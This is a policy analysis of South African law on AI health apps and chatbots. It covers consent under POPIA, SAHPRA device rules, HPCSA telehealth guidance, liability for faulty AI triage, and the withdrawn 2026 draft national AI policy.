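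Machinya proposes classifying apps by function. SAHPRA would look at what an app does with health data and how this could affect users, regardless of how the developer describes it. Symptom checking, mental health assessment and continuous monitoring of vital signs would count in favour of regulating an app. His main example is an app that Discovery Health, a large private insurer, presents as a wellness platform even though it offers an AI symptom checker.

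Discovery's symptom checker may not support his argument, because the company invites users to check their symptoms and get guidance in its promotional material, which is part of the existing test. SAHPRA could arguably treat the symptom checker as a device today, in which case the fault lies in how the authority applies the rule. A chatbot that assesses depression but carefully avoids medical language is a better example, because the current test does not cover it.

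A test based on function also needs limits, which Machinya does not set. His list of concerning functions includes medication reminders, but an ordinary phone alarm can also remind someone to take a pill. A general-purpose chatbot that people use for counselling would be even harder to classify. SAHPRA, already slow to start registering devices, would also have many more products to assess. Even so, his proposal addresses the gap more directly than Botes's article, which criticises the Medicines Act but proposes most of its amendments to other laws. A narrow version could start with apps that diagnose, score the severity of an illness or recommend treatment.

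### The same user under Botes's scheme

Under the reforms Botes proposes, the first screen of Nomsa's sign-up would explain in isiZulu, in a few plain sentences, what the chatbot collects, with the full terms available behind it. Botes wants this layered consent in all major South African languages. Nomsa would then approve each kind of data separately, so she could fill in the questionnaire but refuse location tracking. The company would need a further opt-in before it shared her mental health data with anyone. Next to that request, it would list on a standard government template every third party that would receive the data and what each would use it for. She could change her mind at any time in the app's settings.

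Much of this would put into practice rights Nomsa already has. POPIA requires specific consent, and section 11 lets people withdraw it. The named list of recipients is new and would fix the problem she has under section 18. Withdrawal would still have limits, because, as Davis and Trott note, consent is difficult to withdraw once an AI system has incorporated the data. Nomsa could stop the company from collecting more, but her old conversations might already have shaped the model.

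People may also not read the new screens. Someone in distress who opens a therapy app in the middle of the night may tap through six requests as quickly as one. Botes cites no evidence that layered or granular consent improves understanding among users like those in Ingwavuma. A small trial could test this, and she has relevant experience from her work on the "low-tech" consent procedure.

Botes would prohibit companies from selling mental health data "without direct and informed user compensation", so a company that paid Nomsa could still sell her data. Payment would most tempt poor users, whom Botes considers the most vulnerable. A ban on selling identifiable mental health data would be simpler and protect them better.

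The other remedies would not require Nomsa to act. Each year the company would assess the privacy risks in how it collects, stores and shares data, explain how it will reduce them, and send the assessment to the Information Regulator. A new unit in the National Consumer Commission would audit app companies and investigate violations. Botes wants heavier fines, modelled on the EU's, which can be a percentage of a company's global revenue. She does not mention that section 112 of the Consumer Protection Act already allows fines of up to 10% of annual turnover. Hiring more staff to bring cases might deter companies more than raising the maximum fine.

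Finally, outside auditors would check the chatbot for bias across racial, cultural and language groups, and an independent AI Ethics Review Board would evaluate its fairness, safety and effectiveness before wide release. Auditors might find, for example, that the chatbot recognises despair in English but misses it in isiZulu. These two measures are the most valuable part of the scheme, because even fully informed consent does not make a harmful chatbot safe. They are also the least developed, since Botes does not say what evidence the board would require or whether it could stop a release.

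### Adapting the law that exists

Cachalia and Klaaren (2022), in *Digitalisation in the Health Sector*, are more optimistic about existing law, which they call "an adaptive resource". They rely on the right to privacy in section 14 of the constitution, which can bind private companies as well as the state, and on the statutes, regulations and professional rules beneath it. Courts and regulators can develop these to deal with new technology. They suggest that the risk assessment required by section 19(2) of POPIA may include a privacy impact assessment. If so, Botes's yearly assessment would mainly add a deadline and a duty to file.

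They admit that POPIA may not reach every problem. Their example is MomConnect, a government service that sends health messages to pregnant women and records their identification numbers. Contracts with private partners govern much of the service, and they suggest that constitutional privacy could fill the gaps. They also concede that South Africa does not yet have the case law to support its constitutional resources. This is a serious weakness for Nomsa, since a student with depression is unlikely to sue a software company to develop privacy law.

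Machinya rejects Cachalia and Klaaren's view and argues that the law is failing to keep pace, but the two sides are mostly discussing different things. Cachalia and Klaaren write about privacy, where broad principles can cover new practices. Machinya is mainly concerned with whether an app is safe and accurate, and the right to privacy can't be interpreted to require clinical trials.

For privacy, their approach suggests a quicker route than Botes's. POPIA provides for codes of conduct that clarify how its conditions apply in a particular sector. Without waiting for parliament, the Information Regulator could issue a code for mental health apps that requires separate opt-ins, plain-language summaries and lists of named recipients. Changes to the intended use test or to the rules on foreign companies would still need new legislation or regulations.

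### Mental privacy

Botes's 2025 article also warns that companies could sell what they learn from people's brain data to advertisers or insurers. Consumer headsets already record electrical activity in the brain, and their makers use it to estimate stress or attention. In *Contextualising Mental Privacy in South Africa*, Botes, Labuschaigne and colleagues (2026) define mental privacy as the right not to have one's thoughts, emotions or mental states accessed, recorded or manipulated without consent. They want POPIA to name neural and mental health data as special personal information. This would change little for mental health data, because their own summary of section 26 shows that health is already in that category. It would make the law clearer for neural data, since a recording that helps someone control a video game may not count as health information.

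The article also revises her approach to consent. Her 2025 proposals assume that users decide alone, but many South Africans make decisions about mental health with relatives, traditional healers or religious leaders. Botes and colleagues cite research in which up to 48.1% of mental health care users in Africa went first to a religious or traditional practitioner. They recommend letting people consult such advisers before consenting, as long as the final choice remains their own. Telling advice from pressure is hard even for a doctor with the family in the room, and they do not explain how an app would do it.

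Her article with T. Naidoo on Chile is more cautious about new law. In the abstract on PhilPeople, they turn to existing constitutional law instead of calling for an immediate constitutional amendment. This is consistent with her proposals for POPIA, since parliament can amend a statute without amending the constitution, and it brings her closer to Cachalia and Klaaren than her 2025 article suggests.

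## Oversight and liability for AI in remote care

In their two telehealth articles, Botes and Lobban argue that South Africa has many rules on remote care but no authority in charge of it. The National Health Act, POPIA, the Medicines Act, two statutes on electronic transactions and access to information, and several HPCSA booklets each govern part of a remote consultation. Botes and Lobban call for such an authority and a national strategy. They also want the law to define who is liable when AI harms a patient, but they don't propose a rule.

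### From in-person visits to telehealth

The South African government adopted a telemedicine strategy in 1998, and in 2001 the medical school in Durban opened what Botes and Lobban call Africa's first university-based telemedicine department. Dusty-Lee Donnelly notes in *First Do No Harm* that the government's strategy failed to bring the promised improvements to poor rural areas.

The HPCSA wrote its first telemedicine guidelines, in 2014, on the assumption that a practitioner would examine the patient in person. A rural doctor could examine someone and consult a specialist by video, but a patient with no practitioner present could not start treatment by phone. Around the same time, the HPCSA warned its members against platforms such as Hello Doctor. It also held an inquiry into Tim Noakes, a professor of sports science, over alleged medical advice on social media, and cleared him in 2017.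 Botes and Lobban believe the restrictions and the warning held telehealth back.

When South Africa locked down in March 2020, practitioners moved to Zoom and WhatsApp almost immediately. The HPCSA let them treat patients they had never met, at first only for the duration of the pandemic. Its revised guidelines of December 2021 allowed first consultations online under certain conditions, covered more professions, and accepted electronic consent and, in emergencies, verbal consent. The guidelines do not cover AI, and Botes and Lobban still find them restrictive, especially their rules on social media.

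A bigger limitation, as with the symptom checker, is that the HPCSA has no power over a company that runs a triage chatbot without employing registered practitioners.

### Who supervises a chatbot on WhatsApp

Botes and Lobban are most concerned about automated triage and health advice on messaging platforms. They conclude that no health regulator oversees these tools, because South Africa has not finished introducing device registration.

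This goes too far, because SAHPRA's September 2025 notice gives a symptom-checker or "virtual doctor" chatbot as an example of a medical device that uses generative AI, and makes no exception for chatbots that patients reach through WhatsApp. The company behind such a chatbot needs an establishment licence, must report incidents such as a misdiagnosis that delays treatment, and should notify SAHPRA before making significant changes to the algorithm. Botes and Lobban don't discuss the notice. They submitted their article five months before it appeared, but the journal accepted the article more than five months afterwards.

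SAHPRA treats a general-purpose language model as a medical device only if someone adapts it to a medical purpose, though an instruction prompt can be enough to do this. So when a person asks an ordinary chatbot about stomach pain, no South African health regulator oversees the answer, even if a licensed triage service would have given the same one.

The authors also say that SAHPRA lacks the expertise to oversee complex AI. They cite no evidence, but SAHPRA's own account of generative AI makes the claim plausible. A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, no finite set of tests can cover everything it might say, and developers of the best-known models seldom disclose their training data. A company that cannot meet a standard requirement may ask SAHPRA whether its best available information is enough. SAHPRA would need considerable expertise to answer that well, and it says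 it is still building capacity.

SAHPRA also has many other products to deal with. More than 200,000 different devices are in use in South Africa and over 2,500 companies hold licences, according to allAfrica's *Medical Devices Aren't Regulated in SA, but That Is Set to Change*. SAHPRA planned to pilot registration with 32 products for HIV and tuberculosis, including condoms and X-ray machines. In that pilot, accredited outside bodies would assess safety and performance, as in Europe, and SAHPRA would use either their findings or approvals from abroad. If it handles AI the same way, it will need fewer specialists, but its staff will still have to judge whether an assessor understood the software.

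### Booklet 20 and the doctors' objections

When Botes and Lobban discuss AI, they cover only the HPCSA's short February 2025 guidance on social media and leave out the much broader Booklet 20.

The South African Medical Association's AI task team commented on the draft of Booklet 20 and complains that the HPCSA ignored its suggestions. The team supports the booklet's basic approach, which keeps the practitioner accountable for every decision, but objects that the HPCSA never defines meaningful human oversight. For example, a doctor who approves a long queue of AI triage results without reading them has technically made the final decision. The team adds that such superficial approval might breach POPIA's rule on automated decisions.

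It recommends three risk tiers with safeguards for each, a standard consent form, local testing for bias, and a complaints procedure. It also recommends that companies selling AI to South African health services agree to settle disputes in the country. Otherwise, doctors may end up liable for faults in foreign software that they could neither see nor fix.

Booklet 20 allows practitioners to use only technology that is not secret. Developers of the leading language models keep their training data secret, so this provision alone would rule out most chatbots if read strictly. The task team would rather have SAHPRA set minimum standards and publish a list of approved tools. That is a better rule, but SAHPRA would need to start assessing products before it could publish the list.

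The task team wants the HPCSA, SAHPRA, the Information Regulator and the national research ethics council to clarify which of them does what, and does not ask for a new authority. This would be cheaper than Botes and Lobban's plan and could start without legislation, but it would still leave general-purpose chatbots without a regulator.

### The strategy and the roadmap

The 2025 editorial proposes that South Africa write a national strategy for AI in health care, set up a central digital health authority, train health workers to evaluate and use AI, and build a secure exchange for hospitals and clinics to share patient data. The authority would harmonise the rules and certify products.

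By 2026 the authority had changed, and would now oversee AI in South Africa generally, with a panel of experts handling digital health. Botes and Lobban don't explain the change, but it matters because a health authority could concentrate on clinical safety, whereas a general one would also have to deal with AI in banks, schools and police stations.

The 2026 article arranges 16 recommendations in three stages. Ten are immediate, including the authority, clearer legal definitions, spending on infrastructure, ethical guidelines and staff training. The second stage, two to five years out, covers AI diagnostics, public digital literacy and an AI-enabled national health record. The last stage, beyond five years, covers hospitals that use AI throughout, an "AI-first" public health strategy and South African leadership in the field. Because the article lists ten immediate priorities and gives no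 costs for them, a health minister would have little basis for deciding where to begin.

Botes and Lobban take their phases for adopting the technology from a 2025 World Economic Forum white paper, starting with triage chatbots and moving on to remote diagnostics and home monitoring. This order is a problem because Parliament would probably need years to create the authority to supervise the chatbots, and they would spread before it existed. Botes and Lobban notice a similar difficulty with patient records. The National Health Insurance Act provides for a national information system, but nobody knows who will build it, and staff may have to work with AI before the basic systems are running.

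They also accept that AI cannot fix unequal access without investment in broadband, electricity, devices and digital skills, which are all unevenly spread. They write that maladministration and corruption in the state sector dampen hopes for a well-regulated telehealth system. This counts against their main proposal, because the new authority would be a state body with the power to certify products that companies badly want certified. It would need safeguards such as published decisions and independent appointments, but they suggest none.

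### The Malta model

Botes and Lobban model the authority on the Malta Digital Innovation Authority, which Malta established by statute in 2018. It runs a certification scheme for innovative technology and, according to them, is responsible for overseeing the country's AI strategy. They point out that Malta set up this body with a population of only about 570,000, while South Africa has no equivalent despite its far greater needs.

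The certification is voluntary. Developers can apply for it to show that a product is trustworthy, but careless ones can skip it. This is a poor arrangement for triage chatbots, because the products that most need inspection are the least likely to get it.

Malta can rely on a voluntary scheme because it belongs to the European Union, whose binding rules on medical devices and AI already apply there. The authority's certificates supplement those rules. South Africa has not yet begun registering devices, so copying the Maltese scheme would give it the certificates without the underlying rules. Botes and Lobban also report that a separate steering committee oversees Malta's digital health policy, so the authority does not run digital health alone.

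South Africa also has more than 60 million people, over 100 times as many as Malta, and its nine provinces run most public health care, so a small office could not know every hospital in the country personally. A single point of contact for developers could still work there, as could technical audits if they were compulsory for high-risk tools. But the paper gives no evidence of what the Maltese authority has achieved in health care, such as how many clinical products it has certified or whether patients are safer.

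### When triage goes wrong

Botes and Lobban say that liability remains unresolved and that clearer regulation would define it. Most of the legal analysis has to come from Donnelly's article.

Under South African common law, a patient who sues a practitioner must normally prove negligence, which means that the practitioner fell short of what a reasonable colleague would have done. The patient must also show that the conduct was wrongful and caused the harm. This test works well enough if a doctor accepts an AI's suggestion without thinking. As Donnelly explains in *First Do No Harm*, it may fail if the harm comes from a hidden flaw that no reasonable doctor could have anticipated. The doctor is then not at fault, and the AI can't be, because the law treats it as a thing. It would also be very hard to hold anyone vicariously liable for the AI's mistake. There was no case law on this situation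 when Donnelly wrote in 2022.

Suppose Sipho goes to a private clinic in a small town where the doctors work by video link. He answers questions about his stomach pain and fever on a triage tool made abroad, which classifies his illness as a mild infection and sends him home. His appendix bursts the next day, and he spends three weeks in hospital.

If a nurse approved the result, Sipho could sue her and the clinic as her employer. He would have to prove that a reasonable nurse would have recognised the warning signs, and that seeing a doctor that day would probably have prevented the rupture. With textbook symptoms, he would have a good chance.

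If no practitioner looked at the result, Sipho would have to argue that the clinic itself was negligent in choosing the tool or letting it work unsupervised. SAHPRA's notice and Booklet 20 don't create a right to compensation, but his lawyer could use them as evidence that a careful clinic tests its tools on local patients and keeps a human available to step in. If the clinic had done all this and the tool still harmed him, Sipho would lose, however serious his injuries, which is the gap that worries Donnelly.

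That leaves the developer, but at common law Sipho would need to prove carelessness from documents in another country, assuming a South African court had jurisdiction at all. The Consumer Protection Act looks more promising because section 61 makes suppliers strictly liable for defective goods, so he would not have to prove carelessness. Software can count as goods, and the Act protects users as well as buyers. But one wrong answer doesn't prove a defect, since a tool that is usually right may be as safe as people can reasonably expect. Donnelly also warns that the Act's defences considerably weaken section 61. One applies if the defect did not exist when the supplier delivered the goods, and a developer might use it for a tool that changed as it learned from new patients.

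Donnelly adds that the Act does not cover goods and services supplied to the state, which seems to exclude tools in public hospitals. Section 61 may still apply to those tools, because section 5(5) keeps it in force for goods supplied under exempt transactions. The clinic has less protection than Sipho, because a company with an annual turnover above R2 million can't rely on the Act as a consumer. If the clinic had to pay him, it could therefore recover the money only if its contract with the developer allowed it.

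Donnelly argues that South Africa should consider a strict liability statute with compulsory insurance, along with product liability reform for developers. If the clinic were strictly liable, Sipho would only have to prove that the tool's mistake caused his injury. The clinic's insurer would pay him and could then try to recover the money from the developer. For foreign developers, she recommends a rule like one proposed in the EU, which would apply wherever someone uses the technology, regardless of where the software is located.

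She recognises that insurance could be prohibitively expensive and that heavy liability could discourage small developers. She does not discuss the risk that clinics would keep using nurses for triage even after the AI had become safer. This could happen if clinics were strictly liable for the AI but liable for nurses only when the nurses were negligent. Parliament could avoid this by covering all triage errors, but that would be a much larger and more expensive reform.

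Botes and Lobban's single authority would change less for Sipho than their article suggests. It could refuse to license the tool, or require the clinic to record every triage decision, which would make his case easier to prove. It could also make insurance a condition of the licence. But it could not decide who owes him money unless parliament gave it a rule to apply. The statute on liability would help him more than the authority, and parliament could pass the statute without creating the authority.

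### The national AI policy

South Africa still has no national AI policy to settle these questions. In November 2026, the officials rewriting the policy told members of parliament that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The parliamentary committee was meanwhile considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

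The South African government had seemed to reject a single AI regulator. In February 2026, Baker McKenzie's *South African AI policy moves towards approval* (2026) described a plan to leave AI to the existing regulators in each sector. The government's position was less clear in the April draft, which included an AI Regulatory Authority that would carry out audits and issue certificates, as TechCentral reported, along with an ethics board, an ombudsperson and several other new bodies.

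The *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) would not have immediately produced the health strategy Botes and Lobban wanted. In the explanatory note, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies left the details to later strategies for individual sectors. It listed manufacturing, energy, infrastructure, transport and trade, and allowed for others, but did not list health.

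On 26 April, before the consultation period ended, the minister announced the draft's withdrawal because an internal inquiry had confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The withdrawal took effect on 12 June, when the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published its *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) in the government gazette. Van Rooyen's *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (2026) reported that the new version is due before cabinet by March 2027 and that the public can comment only after that. Any authority that depends on the policy is therefore still some time away.

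The withdrawn draft did include one proposal for patients like Sipho, an AI Insurance Superfund to compensate people harmed by AI when liability is hard to determine, according to Deneys' *South Africa's draft artificial intelligence policy*. It was modelled on the Road Accident Fund, which compensates people injured on South Africa's roads only if they can show that a driver was negligent or otherwise in the wrong. If the superfund copied that rule, Sipho would again have to prove fault before it could help him.
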